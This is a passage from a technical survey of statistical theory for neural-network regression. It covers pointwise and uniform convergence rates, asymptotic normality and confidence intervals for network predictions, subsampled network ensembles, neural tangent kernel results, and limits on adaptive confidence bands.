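where p(x) is the density of the inputs at x. Where observations are eight times rarer, the bound is twice as large. A kernel estimator with one smoothing width cannot adjust in this way, because it averages over the same distance everywhere.

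The proof is by contradiction. Let t be the rate at x, and suppose the estimate lies K × t above m there. Because its slope is limited, the estimate stays well above m on an interval around x. We can replace it on a short interval with a function that lies between the estimate and m and also has slope at most 1. Since the estimate minimises the training loss, this replacement cannot fit the data better. But the squared changes in the fitted values sum to order K² log n, and the noise can account for only about K^(2/3) log n, which is a contradiction for large K. The argument covers every minimiser, even when several fit equally well.

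The result extends to ReLU networks with one hidden layer of at least n − 1 units, if the same slope limit applies to the network. Such a network can represent any function that is linear between neighbouring observations, because the function needs at most n − 1 pieces. Every least-squares network in this class is therefore also a least-squares fit among all functions with that slope limit. The slope limit, rather than the size of the network, controls the error.

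Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov leave open the cases of several inputs and of smoothness above 1. For smoothness above 1, the replacement function would also have to match higher derivatives. They expect the analogous rate to hold if the smoothness β exceeds d/2, which for d = 10 inputs means more than five derivatives. For rougher functions, they consider the local rate unclear.

### Deep ReLU networks for time series

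Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks*, applies the slope argument to deep networks. The inputs are the previous d values of a series, and the observations are dependent, but the dependence fades exponentially with time. Wu first bounds the average error and then proves that the network converges uniformly on a box of inputs, under three further conditions:

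- With probability approaching 1, the slope of the fitted network stays below a finite limit, which may grow with n.
- The density of the inputs stays above a positive constant.
- If L is the slope of the error function, L^d times the bound on the average squared error goes to zero.

The theorem gives no convergence rate. The average-error bound allows the box to grow with n, but the uniform result requires the density to stay above a positive constant on the box, which is impossible if the box's volume grows without limit. The uniform result therefore covers only series that remain within a fixed range. Wu notes that convergence at a single input requires the slope and density conditions only in a ball around that input.

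The condition on L is hard to meet when there are many inputs. With ten inputs and an average squared error of 0.0001, L must be small compared with 2.5. Wu suggests limiting the weight matrices during training. The slope of a ReLU network is at most the product of the largest factors by which its matrices can stretch a vector. But the depth in the theorem grows like log n. If there are log n matrices and each can stretch a vector by at most a factor c, the limit on the slope is n^(log c). With ten inputs and smoothness 10, Wu's average-error rate then meets the third condition only if c is below about 1.05. The true slope is often smaller than this product, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Limiting the matrices also shrinks the class of networks, and the theorem on average error is for the class without that limit.

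### What remains unproven for networks in practical use

Researchers usually train deep networks without limiting their slope or higher derivatives. For deep ReLU networks trained this way, there is no proof that the error goes to zero at a given input, let alone uniformly. The exception is very wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values, because these behave almost like linear estimators. Smooth activations such as SiLU and GELU are common in current networks, but the theorem of Ding and colleagues applies only to the least-squares network within a class with bounded derivatives, and ordinary training does not enforce those bounds.

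The results for networks trained by gradient descent do not fill this gap. The rates that *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) lists for them all concern the average error. A proof of convergence at a single point would also have to allow for imperfect training. Even for one input variable and a known bound on the slope, Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov leave open how far the training loss can be above its minimum before the uniform rate is lost.

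## Is a neural network's prediction at a point asymptotically normal?

Limit theorems at a fixed input x exist for two kinds of network estimate. One fits only the last layer of a network and leaves the inner weights at random values. The other averages many networks, each trained on a different subsample of the data. In both cases the random part of the error is approximately normal under stated conditions. A confidence interval for m(x) also requires the bias at x to be small compared with the standard error, which the theorems for trained networks assume rather than prove.

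### Why the textbook argument fails

Classical statistics has a standard argument for models with a fixed number of weights. Suppose that m(x) = f(x, θ*) for some vector of true weights θ*, and that θ̂ minimises the squared error on the sample. If θ̂ converges to θ*, the loss near θ* is approximately quadratic, which gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ × (1/n) Σ ε_i ∇f(X_i, θ*).

Here ∇f is the vector of derivatives of f with respect to the weights, and H is the mean of ∇f ∇fᵀ. The right side is an average of independent terms, so θ̂ is approximately normal. The prediction at x changes almost linearly with small changes in the weights, so it is approximately normal too.

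For a network, θ̂ has no single θ* to converge to, because reordering the units of a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 orderings. In a ReLU network, we can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and its constant by any a > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by a without changing the function. Each hidden unit therefore gives a curve of weights that all produce the same function, so H has at least one zero eigenvalue per hidden unit and no inverse.

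The loss is also not convex, so training can stop at a stationary point that is not a global minimum. The number of weights has to grow with n, because a network of fixed size cannot approximate a general m arbitrarily well, and the quadratic approximation must then hold in a growing number of dimensions. Even the best network of a given size differs from m(x) by an unknown amount, and the fit has no explicit formula from which to compute its bias.

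*Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (2025) avoids part of this problem. It gives a confidence bound at a fixed x, and its examples include a multilayer network trained to a point where the gradient of its penalised loss is zero, which need not be the global minimum. But the bound is centred on the expected prediction, E m̂(x), so the bias remains unknown.

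### Treating the function as the unknown

A sieve is a family of functions that grows with the sample size n, such as all networks with one hidden layer of K units, where K rises with n. Sieve theory treats the function as the unknown, regardless of which weights produce it. Xiaohong Chen and Halbert White published normality results for neural-network sieve estimators in 1999. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) derives a limiting distribution for networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activation, and remarks that few such results existed.

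The theory works best for numbers that summarise the whole function. A number Ψ(m) is a smooth functional if a small change v in the function changes it by approximately ∫ v(x) ψ(x) P(dx), for some function ψ with a finite average square. For example, if Ψ(m) = ∫ m(x)² P(dx), then

Ψ(m̂) − Ψ(m) = 2 ∫ m(x)(m̂(x) − m(x)) P(dx) + ∫ (m̂(x) − m(x))² P(dx).

In the first integral, errors at different inputs partly cancel, and its standard error is of order 1/√n. The second integral is the average squared error, which is negligible if its square root shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). At the minimax rate this requires β > d/2, which means more than five derivatives when there are ten inputs, unless m has a simpler structure that lets networks converge faster. The bias in the first integral must also be negligible.

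The earlier histogram with 100 bins and a million observations shows the cancellation. The standard error of its estimate at a single input is 0.01, but the standard error of the estimated average of m over all inputs is only 0.001. With 1,000 bins, the standard error at a single input rises to 0.032, while that of the average stays at 0.001.

When the inputs are continuous, the value m(x₀) at one input is not a smooth functional, because no function ψ with a finite mean square satisfies ∫ v(x) ψ(x) P(dx) = v(x₀) for every v. For a histogram with M equally likely bins, ψ equals M on the bin containing x₀ and zero elsewhere, so its mean square is M, which grows without limit as bins are added. The narrow peak described earlier has height 1, but with ten uniform inputs its root mean square is only about 0.000065. A small average error therefore controls the error in smooth functionals but not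 the error at a single point.

### Networks with random inner weights

*Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, from November 2026, proves that the prediction at a point is asymptotically normal for networks with one hidden layer of K units with random weights. The method fits only the output weights, by least squares with a ridge penalty (λ times the sum of their squares), so the fit is a linear regression on K features.

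Redundant features make asymptotic normality difficult to prove. If the hidden weights lie in a bounded set, many units compute nearly the same function, and the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is at most of order K^(−2/(d+1)). Classical theory for splines requires this eigenvalue to stay bounded away from zero. The new theorem uses a weaker condition, that the prediction at x does not depend mainly on combinations of features whose variance is small compared with the ridge penalty λ. It also limits the growth of K and the bias from the penalty.

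The limiting distribution is centred on the best approximation to m that the K features can form. An interval for m(x) therefore needs a separate proof that the approximation error at x is negligible. One worked example has such a proof. The input is uniform on [−1, 1], m(x) = x, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and K is about n^(2/5). Each hidden unit has a random slope between −1 and 1 and a random constant between 2 and 3. The argument of every ReLU unit is then at least 1, so no unit ever bends, and the covariance matrix has rank 2 however large K is. Nevertheless,

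√n (m̂(x) − m(x)) → normal with mean 0 and variance σ²(1 + 3x²).

This is exactly the variance of an ordinary straight-line fit for this input distribution. The example proves that intervals can be valid even when features are redundant. It doesn't test the bias, because m and all the features are straight lines.

In simulations with one input and a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁶, nominal 95% intervals for the integral of m² had 88–93% coverage with 100 observations and 15 units, and 94–95% coverage with 3,000 observations and 40 units. For a function with a narrow bump at zero, a penalty of 10⁻⁴ affected the estimate of m(0) much more than the estimate of a weighted average of m. A penalty of 10⁻² caused large bias and very poor coverage for both. These last intervals came from a bootstrap, which the theory does not cover.

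### Averaging networks trained on subsamples

The proof that subsampled forests are asymptotically normal doesn't use the fact that the base estimates are trees. If we replace each tree with a neural network trained on s observations, the average over all subsamples is still a U-statistic, and its projection still has variance s²V₁/n, where V₁ is the variance of a single observation's effect on the expected prediction. V₁ also equals the covariance between the predictions of two networks whose training sets share exactly one observation.

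Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, use this argument for normal, binary and count outcomes. They write m(x) = h(f₀(x)), where h is known and the network estimates f₀. With normal noise, h(z) = z and f₀ is the regression function itself. For binary outcomes, h(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The method has five steps:

1. Draw B random subsamples of size s = n^κ.
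2. Train a network on each with a gradient-based algorithm. With normal noise, the criterion is the squared error.
3. Average the B networks' outputs at x to get f̂(x).
4. Estimate the standard error with the infinitesimal jackknife, and subtract a correction for the finite number of networks.
5. Report the interval from h(f̂(x) − 1.96 se) to h(f̂(x) + 1.96 se).

With the correction, B only needs to be of the same order as n. In a simulation with 700 observations and 1,400 networks, the actual standard deviation of f̂(x) was 0.31 on average. The estimate was 0.40 without the correction and 0.31 with it.

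### What the theorem assumes

Meng and Li prove that f̂(x) is asymptotically normal around f₀(x) for x in a set whose probability approaches 1. Let s^(−c) be Schmidt-Hieber's rate for the squared average error of a network trained on s observations, without logarithms. The main assumptions are:

- **Structure.** The function f₀ is a composition of smooth functions, and the networks are bounded, with a limited number of nonzero weights.
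- **Training.** On each subsample, the expected training loss exceeds its global minimum by at most a constant times s^(−c) L log² s, where L is the depth.
- **Influence of single observations.** At every x, V₁ is at least of order s^(−(1+ε)) for some ε > 0.
- **Bias.** The bias of a single network at x is at most a constant times the smallest error at x that any network in the class attains.
- **Subsamples.** κ lies between 1/(1 + c) and 1, and B is at least of order n.

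The lower limit on κ comes from requiring the squared bias, of order s^(−c), to be negligible next to the variance, of order s/n. For the earlier sum of five functions of two inputs with smoothness 2, c is 2/3 and κ must exceed 0.6, so with a million observations each subsample must contain more than about 4,000. For a function of ten inputs with only a bounded slope, c is 1/6 and the limit rises to about 139,000. Wager and Athey's forests require subsamples of 828,000 in that case, but Wager and Athey prove their bound on the bias, while Meng and Li assume theirs.

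Taken literally, the bias condition also requires an exactly unbiased network. The class contains constant networks, and one of them equals f₀(x) at the chosen x, so the smallest attainable error at a single input is zero. Meng and Li presumably mean the error of one network that approximates f₀ well everywhere. As printed, their result on bias also requires more nonzero weights than their limit on network size permits.

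The conditions on V₁ and on bias interact. As for trees, V₁ is at most V/s, where V is the variance of a single network's prediction. If individual networks converge at the rate s^(−c), V shrinks at least that fast, so V₁ is at most of order s^(−(1+c)), up to logarithms. The variance of the average is then at most of order s^(1−c)/n instead of s/n. A squared bias of order s^(−c) would exceed this bound by a factor of n/s, whatever the subsample size. The networks must therefore again be undersmoothed, meaning larger than the most accurate size.

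### Coverage in simulations

Meng and Li simulated binary and count outcomes that depended on only three of ten independent normal inputs. Each ensemble had 1,400 ReLU networks, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and 9,729 weights each. They used early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They repeated each experiment 300 times and averaged the coverage over 80 fixed test inputs.

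| Outcome | n | Subsample size | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 400 | 121 | 91.7% | 0.46 |
| Binary | 400 | 220 | 94.6% | 0.39 |
| Binary | 700 | 189 | 93.6% | 0.31 |
| Binary | 700 | 364 | 92.9% | 0.26 |
| Count | 400 | 121 | 88.6% | 0.86 |
| Count | 400 | 220 | 94.3% | 1.02 |
| Count | 700 | 189 | 90.7% | 0.67 |
| Count | 700 | 364 | 94.5% | 0.72 |

The coverage is good, but the intervals are wide. For binary outcomes the interval is for a probability, so a width of 0.39 spans more than a third of the possible range. Good average coverage over test inputs can also hide poor coverage at individual inputs.

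When coverage fell short, bias was usually the reason. In the worst row of the table, the estimates of f₀ were too low by 0.32 on average, almost as much as their standard error of 0.36. Networks with only 30 units per layer had coverage between 82% and 85% for binary outcomes with 700 observations and subsamples of 189. With 20 inputs, 400 observations and subsamples of 121, coverage for count outcomes was 77%. It rose to 94% with 2,000 observations and κ = 0.9. The estimated standard errors stayed accurate. Meng and Li call reducing the bias an open problem.

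Forests performed about as well under the same procedure. With 700 observations and the larger subsamples, their coverage was 94% for both outcomes, with average widths of 0.31 for binary outcomes and 0.69 for counts. Meng and Li also applied both methods to 2,632 intensive-care patients. Networks and forests ranked the patients' risk of readmission equally well, but the networks' intervals averaged 0.12 wide and the forests' 0.23. The true risks are unknown, so the networks' narrower intervals may be more precise or may miss the true risk more often.

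### The extension to survival times

*Beyond Consistency* (Ghosal, Meng and Li, 2026) extends the method to survival data, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. It uses the Cox model, in which a patient's risk of dying at any moment is a baseline risk times exp(g₀(x)), and estimates g₀ with an ensemble of subsampled networks.

Their conditions make the undersmoothing explicit. Each network has about s^δ times as many nonzero weights as the most accurate one. This lowers the approximation error, but the bound on a single network's squared error then shrinks only like s^(−(c−δ)), up to logarithms. Training must bring the criterion within that order of its best attainable value. The bias condition requires the trained networks' mean at x to differ from g(x) by at most little more than the order of g's error at x, where g is the network that approximates g₀ best over all inputs.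 This corrects the earlier condition as literally stated, but it still assumes something about what training produces.

If V₁ is at least of order s^(−ν), the theorem allows

1/(2 − ν + m₀) < κ < 1/(ν + c − δ),

where s^(−m₀) is roughly the order of the squared approximation error. For the sum of five functions and δ = 0.4, m₀ is about 1.47. By the argument above, ν is at least about 1.27, and at that value κ must lie between 0.45 and 0.65.

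The simulations worked best with much larger subsamples. With 800 observations, ten inputs and 1,000 networks, average coverage was 87% to 89% at κ = 0.85 and 94% to 95% at κ = 0.95. Coverage fell sharply as κ approached 1, where the networks share almost all their data and the estimated standard error is no longer reliable. κ = 0.95 satisfies the upper limit only if c − δ is below about 0.026, and the theorem's bound on a single network's error then hardly shrinks.

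The intervals for g₀(x) at κ = 0.95 were about 1.7 wide, so on the relative-risk scale they run from less than half the estimate to more than double it. Bootstrap intervals from a single network had 99% coverage on the most complicated of the three test functions, but they were 2.6 wide.

### How far a researcher can check the assumptions

Meng and Li describe the training condition as a technical device that separates optimisation from inference. It is hard to check because nobody knows the global minimum of the loss, and it is loose at realistic sample sizes. For the sum of five functions, subsamples of 100,000 and a depth of log₂ s, the permitted gap is about 1 if the constant is 1, which is as large as the noise variance in the earlier examples. A gap of that size could easily shift the prediction at x, so the result relies mainly on the separate bias condition to rule out such a shift.

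The influence of single observations is easier to examine. The estimated standard error gives an estimate of V₁, and the spread of the networks' predictions gives an estimate of V. Repeating these estimates for several subsample sizes would indicate whether V₁ falls too fast, but only at the chosen inputs and up to the available sample size.

Bias does not show in the spread of the predictions. A researcher can vary the subsample size or the training settings and see whether the average prediction changes. If it does, at least one version is biased, but a stable prediction can still be wrong, for example when every version flattens the same narrow peak. The training settings also affect the width of the intervals. In Meng and Li's binary example with 700 observations and subsamples of 364, reducing the weight decay from 0.02 to 0.0002 widened the average interval from 0.26 to 0.43, while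 coverage stayed near 93%.

### A single network, and all inputs at once

The theorems for subsampled networks apply to an average of at least about n networks, whereas most researchers train only one. They do not establish that a single network's error is normal. The average's variance is at most about s/n times that of a network trained on s observations. In the example with 700 observations and subsamples of 364, the average's standard error is therefore at least 28% smaller than that of one such network, so an interval as wide as the average's would be too narrow around the single network's prediction.

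These results also do not give a confidence band over all x. Ghosal and colleagues prove joint normality for any fixed list of inputs, provided that the estimates at those inputs do not become perfectly correlated. This gives valid intervals for the relative risk of two patients. The shaded regions in their lung-cancer analysis are pointwise intervals. The theorem also excludes a small set of inputs that can change with n and that the researcher cannot identify. The paper on random inner weights leaves uniform bands to future work.

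Ritzwoller and Syrgkanis's bound on the gap between an average over subsamples and its projection holds at many inputs at once and is not specific to trees. It may supply part of the argument for a confidence band, since it could control the random part of the error on a fine grid. But the bias would also have to be negligible at every grid point, and for trained networks this is an assumption even at one point.

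## Do the theorems cover networks trained by gradient descent?

Most of the theorems in the last three sections assume that the network's size suits the unknown smoothness of m and that its training loss is close to the lowest possible. In practice, researchers use networks with far more weights than observations, start from random weights, and run gradient descent for a limited time. Training is then likely to end at a local minimum, as *Semiparametric M-estimation with overparameterized neural networks* (2025) points out.

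In a very large network, minimizing the training loss is also the wrong goal. If all inputs differ, such a network can reproduce every outcome exactly, including its noise. Several groups have proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest training loss when the network is wide enough, but Kohler cites a proof that the resulting networks do not predict well on new data. A useful theorem must therefore show that gradient descent finds a good fit and that something other than the network's size keeps it from fitting the noise.

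### Very wide networks as kernel regression

Let f_t(x) be the network's output after training time t, and ∇f_t(x) the vector of its derivatives with respect to the weights. Suppose training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on half the mean squared error. By the chain rule, the output at x changes at the rate

df_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ K_t(x, X_i) (f_t(X_i) − Y_i), with K_t(x, x′) = ∇f_t(x) · ∇f_t(x′).

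In an ordinary network, K_t changes during training. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in a very wide network it stays close to a fixed function K, the neural tangent kernel. For example, suppose a network's output is the sum of H units in one hidden layer, divided by √H. With a million units, the output's derivative with respect to each unit's weights is of order 0.001. If every weight moves by 0.001 in the right direction, the output changes by about 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. The network can therefore fit the data with very small changes to its weights, and its derivatives hardly change.

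With K fixed, the equation is linear and has an explicit solution. If the output is zero at the start,

f_t(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−tK/n)) Y,

where k(x) lists the values K(x, X_i), K is now also the n × n matrix of values K(X_i, X_j), I is the identity matrix and Y lists the outcomes. The prediction is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs and the training time, as in a purely random forest. This is why the arguments for linear estimators apply.

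The training time controls the amount of smoothing. Each eigenvector of K/n is a pattern across the observations, and by time t the network has fitted a share 1 − e^(−μt) of the pattern with eigenvalue μ. At t = 100, it has fitted practically all of a pattern with μ = 0.1, but only about 10% of one with μ = 0.001. Patterns with small eigenvalues vary rapidly and contain mostly noise.

The required widths are enormous. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a computer-checked proof that training error shrinks exponentially fast under gradient flow for a wide enough network with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. With explicit constants, the theorem needs about 10^15 units for 16 observations and 10^16 or more for 32. It doesn't bound the network's distance from m.

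### Average and uniform error with early stopping

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*, prove that a ReLU network with several hidden layers, trained by gradient flow and stopped at the right time, attains the minimax rate for the average error. They measure the smoothness of m by an index s relative to the kernel, and the squared average error is of order

n^(−s(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)).

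This is Stone's rate for β = s(d+1)/2. Kohler objects that smoothness conditions defined through a kernel are hard to interpret, but the exponents make the two scales easy to compare.

The kernel's jth eigenvalue shrinks like j^(−(d+1)/d). With one input and s = 1, the best stopping time is of order n^(2/3), or 10,000 at a million observations. By then the network has largely fitted the patterns with eigenvalues above 1/10,000, which are about the first 100. The most accurate histogram in the earlier example also had 100 bins. Li and colleagues show that choosing the stopping time on a second sample preserves the convergence rate.

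Their proof needs the network to be close to kernel regression at all inputs at once. Most earlier results established this only at a fixed input, which gives little information about the average error, and Li and colleagues point out that two earlier papers overlooked the difference. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (2020) proved a uniform result for a variant of gradient descent that averages the weights over time. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (2023) proved one for networks with one hidden layer and one input. For deeper networks with layers of width H, Li and colleagues bound the gap between the network and kernel regression by a quantity of order H^(−1/12) √(log H). If the constant is 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes more than 10^35 units per layer.

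They also bound the largest error over a bounded set of inputs, which shrinks like

n^(−(s−1)(d+1)/(2s(d+1)+2d)).

This is one of the few uniform guarantees for a network trained by gradient descent, but it requires a very smooth regression function m. The exponent in the rate is zero at s = 1, so with ten inputs the smoothness β must exceed 5.5 for the bound to shrink as n grows. For β = 10 the rate is n^(−0.15), which is 0.13 at a million observations, compared with a minimax rate of 0.024. The uniform error of the least-squares ReLU network can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/11), because exact minimisation allows narrow peaks that early stopping limits.

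Without early stopping, even the average error is larger. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and noisy outcomes, Li and colleagues prove that the error of the fully trained network shrinks more slowly than any power of n. With one input variable, the fully trained network is nearly a set of straight lines joining neighbouring observations. Halfway between two observations, its prediction is the mean of their outcomes. Averaged over x, the variance of the prediction is two thirds of the noise variance at every sample size. Other papers find that fitting the noise can be harmless, but they let the number of input variables grow with n.

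### Normality and the randomness of training

Two networks trained on the same data from different random weights give different predictions. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, separate this training randomness from the sampling error. They add a penalty, λ times the squared distance of the weights from their starting values, and train to the end. In the kernel regime the fitted network is

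s(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + λnI)⁻¹ (Y − s(X)),

where s is the untrained network and s(X) lists its outputs at the observed inputs. Averaging M networks divides the variance due to s by M, but takes M times as much training. Huang and colleagues instead train one extra network from the same starting weights, with every outcome set to zero. It ends at s(x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λnI)⁻¹ s(X), which is exactly the contribution of the random start. Subtracting it leaves k(x)ᵀ (K + λnI)⁻¹ Y.

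They prove that √n times the difference between this corrected prediction and a limit h*(x) is asymptotically normal. The function h* minimises the expected squared error plus a roughness penalty with weight λ₀, the limit of λ. Because λ₀ must be positive, h* is not m. The penalty multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by μ/(μ + λ₀). For λ₀ = 0.01, a pattern with μ = 0.1 keeps 91% of its size and one with μ = 0.001 keeps 9%.

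The penalty keeps h* away from m however wide the network is. The width of an interval for h*(x) shrinks like 1/√n while this bias stays fixed, so wherever h*(x) differs from m(x), the probability of covering m(x) goes to zero. Huang and colleagues overlook the penalty when they argue that the interval approximately applies to m(x) because wide networks can approximate any continuous function. The theorem also requires a kernel with more than d/2 continuous derivatives, so it does not cover the ReLU tangent kernel, which has a kink at x = x′.

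A confidence interval for m(x) would need a penalty that vanishes as n grows and a proof that the bias at x is then small compared with the standard error.

Huang and colleagues avoid estimating the standard error directly by computing corrected predictions on a few separate batches of data, or a few bootstrap samples, and using a t-distribution. Two batches require training only four networks, but the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is then 12.7 instead of 1.96.

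The experiment tested the intervals on data with outcome Σ sin(X_j) plus noise of standard deviation 0.001, where every input lies between 0 and 0.2. The test point was the centre of the input range, and each setting had 100 simulated data sets. The table gives results for 1,024 observations. Intervals based on dropout are a common alternative.

| Inputs d | Coverage, batches | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, dropout | Squared error, one network | Squared error, corrected |
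|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 96% | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 97% | 98% | 93% | 0.00022 | 0.00004 |
| 8 | 95% | 99% | 88% | 0.00085 | 0.00020 |
| 16 | 95% | 97% | 87% | 0.0032 | 0.0007 |

The correction removed at least three quarters of the squared error, more than averaging five networks did. The coverage is a weaker test, because the sine function is almost straight between 0 and 0.2, so bias was unlikely to lower the coverage. With two inputs, an ordinary straight-line fit would miss the true value at the centre by about 0.0003, while the batch intervals extend 0.008 to either side.

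### Deep networks with a fixed training scheme

Kohler avoids the kernel and analyses gradient descent on a deep network directly, for m of ordinary smoothness β ≥ 1/2. His network is a weighted sum of a very large number of small networks, all with the same fixed depth and width and the sigmoid activation. Training goes as follows:

1. Set the output weights to zero. Draw the inner weights from a fixed interval, and the input weights from [−A, A], where A is of order n^(1/(2β+d)) log n.
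2. Run gradient descent on all weights with very small steps. The number of steps is roughly the cube of the number of small networks.
3. Cut off predictions beyond a multiple of ±log n.

For bounded inputs and light-tailed outcomes, the expected squared average error is at most of order

n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε)

for every ε > 0. This is the minimax rate apart from n^ε, which is only 1.15 at a million observations for ε = 0.01, though the constant in the bound depends on ε.

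The gradient steps are so small that the weights stay near their starting values. The network's derivatives therefore stay bounded, which limits its complexity however many weights it has. With so many random small networks, some weighted sum of them close to the starting point approximates m well. The loss is almost convex near the starting point, so gradient descent finds a fit about as good.

The range A acts as a smoothing parameter. A sigmoid unit with input weight A rises from near 0 to near 1 over a distance of order 1/A. The error bound in *Statistically guided deep learning* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2025) contains a term of order A^d/n, up to n^ε and the effect of the inner weights. A histogram with bins of width 1/A has variance of the same order.

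The number of small networks is polynomial in n but too large to be practical. For two inputs and β = 1, Kohler's condition requires it to grow faster than n^4,678. Kohler and Krzyżak acknowledge that nobody can compute this estimate. They propose an algorithm that chooses the step size and the number of steps from the data, and prove the same rate for it. In simulations with one input, their estimate was more accurate than the other methods they tried. In one of their examples, with 100 observations, a network with a standard random start trained with the Adam optimiser returned a constant. Wider starting ranges for the weights let it fit the function.

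Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, extend the rate to time series whose dependence fades exponentially, such as X_{t+1} = (X_t + noise)/√2. Observations about (log n)² steps apart are then almost independent, so dependence should slow the rate only by logarithmic factors, which n^ε absorbs. They also prove that if the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d*, the rate depends on d* instead of d. For example, if β = 2 and ten inputs are all functions of two underlying quantities, the exponent improves from 2/7 to 2/3.

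### Wide networks with bounded weights

Limiting the size of the weights is another way to make extra units harmless. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ a_j max(0, w_j · x + b_j),

and bound the sum of |a_j| ‖(w_j, b_j)‖ by a limit M. For bounded outcomes and β < (d + 3)/2, the least-squares network attains the minimax rate for the squared average error, up to a factor log n. The width has a lower limit but no upper one. With ten inputs, β = 2 and a million observations, M is about 85 and the network needs at least about 19,000 units, ignoring constants. It may have billions.

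The same rate holds if a penalty on this sum replaces the limit, and that penalty has essentially the same solutions as ordinary weight decay. A ReLU network's function stays the same if we multiply a_j by c > 0 and divide w_j and b_j by c. The smallest value of (a_j² + ‖(w_j, b_j)‖²)/2 over all such rescalings is |a_j| ‖(w_j, b_j)‖. Weight decay therefore penalises the sum that Yang and Zhou bound.

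These results close the gap for the network's size but not for training, because they hold for exact minimisers of the constrained or penalised loss, and the proof does not show that gradient descent finds one.

### The price of staying near the start

Units whose weights hardly move keep their original directions in the input space, so the network cannot learn from the outcomes which inputs, or which combinations of them, matter. The ReLU tangent kernel treats all directions alike because it depends on two input vectors only through their lengths and the angle between them. For the earlier example, a sum of five functions of two inputs each, with smoothness 2, the theorem of Li and colleagues gives only the rate for a general function of ten inputs, which at a million observations is 0.019 instead of 0.0001.

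Bounded weights allow more adaptation. A single ReLU unit in an unknown direction is smooth only in the sense that its slope is bounded. With ten inputs, the general rate for such functions is n^(−1/6), or 0.1 at n = 10^6. Yang and Zhou's constrained network estimates the unit at the rate n^(−13/23), or 0.0004, up to the factor log n, because least squares can choose the direction from the data.

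Kohler's scheme resembles the kernel regime here. He notes that the rate stays the same if gradient descent trains only the output weights and the inner weights keep their random values. He expects that a modified architecture would reach the faster rate for sums of functions of a few inputs each, which would cover the example above. For general compositions, Kohler and colleagues state that nobody knows whether gradient descent can attain the fast rates without a network or a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The kernel does suit some simple functions. For low-degree polynomials, gradient descent with an added projection step reaches a nearly minimax rate, according to *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026).

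Networks used in practice often learn features, and *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the kernel approximation may not capture this. Researchers disagree about how strict this limitation is. Earlier work concluded that hidden units in infinitely wide networks do not change during training, and that the kernel's solution no longer depends on the data when the network is also infinitely deep. St-Arnaud (2025) challenges both conclusions in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

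Training in practice also differs from what the theorems assume. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the kernel, which include special scaling factors, an infinitely small learning rate and unlimited training time. Practitioners use finite steps, random subsets of the data and step sizes that adapt during training. These choices can move the weights far from their starting values, where neither the kernel approximation nor Kohler's proof applies.

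## Can any method give confidence bands that adapt to the unknown function?

Better proofs might close many of the gaps described so far, such as the missing limit theorem for Breiman's forest. A different kind of limitation applies to every method, because it depends only on how much one can learn about m from n observations.

An adaptive estimator attains the best rate for whatever smoothness m has, even though the researcher does not know that smoothness. Such estimators exist even when error is measured as the largest over all inputs, as Bull (2011) recounts in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*. An adaptive confidence band would be narrow when m is smooth and wide when m is rough, and would keep its 95% coverage in both cases. Low (1997) proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that this is impossible for an interval at one point of a probability density,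 and noted that the same analysis works for regression. Genovese and Wasserman extended the result to regression bands in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*.

### A bump too small to detect

A researcher has a million observations of one input, uniform on [0, 1], with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and wants a 95% interval for m(x) that is valid for every function with slope at most 1. Suppose that m is zero everywhere, and compare it, as in Stone's proof of the minimax rate, with a function that is zero except for a triangular bump of height h at x. The bump's sides have slope 1, so it ends at a distance h on either side of x.

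The best possible test between the two functions reduces to one normal variable with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 without the bump and √(2nh³/3) with it. For h = n^(−1/3) = 0.01, the mean with the bump is 0.82, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate detects the bump only 20% of the time, even though it uses the bump's exact position and shape.

If the bump is there, the interval can exclude 0.01 in at most 5% of samples. Rejecting the bump whenever the interval excludes 0.01 is therefore a test with an error rate of at most 5%, and such a test can reject in at most 20% of samples when m is zero. The interval must then also contain the true value, 0, in at least 95% of samples. So in at least 75% of samples it contains both 0 and 0.01, and is at least 0.01 wide. Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, prove this bound for any pair of functions.

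The argument uses only the coverage requirement, so it applies to forests, networks and the bootstrap. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) makes the same point about Bayesian methods.

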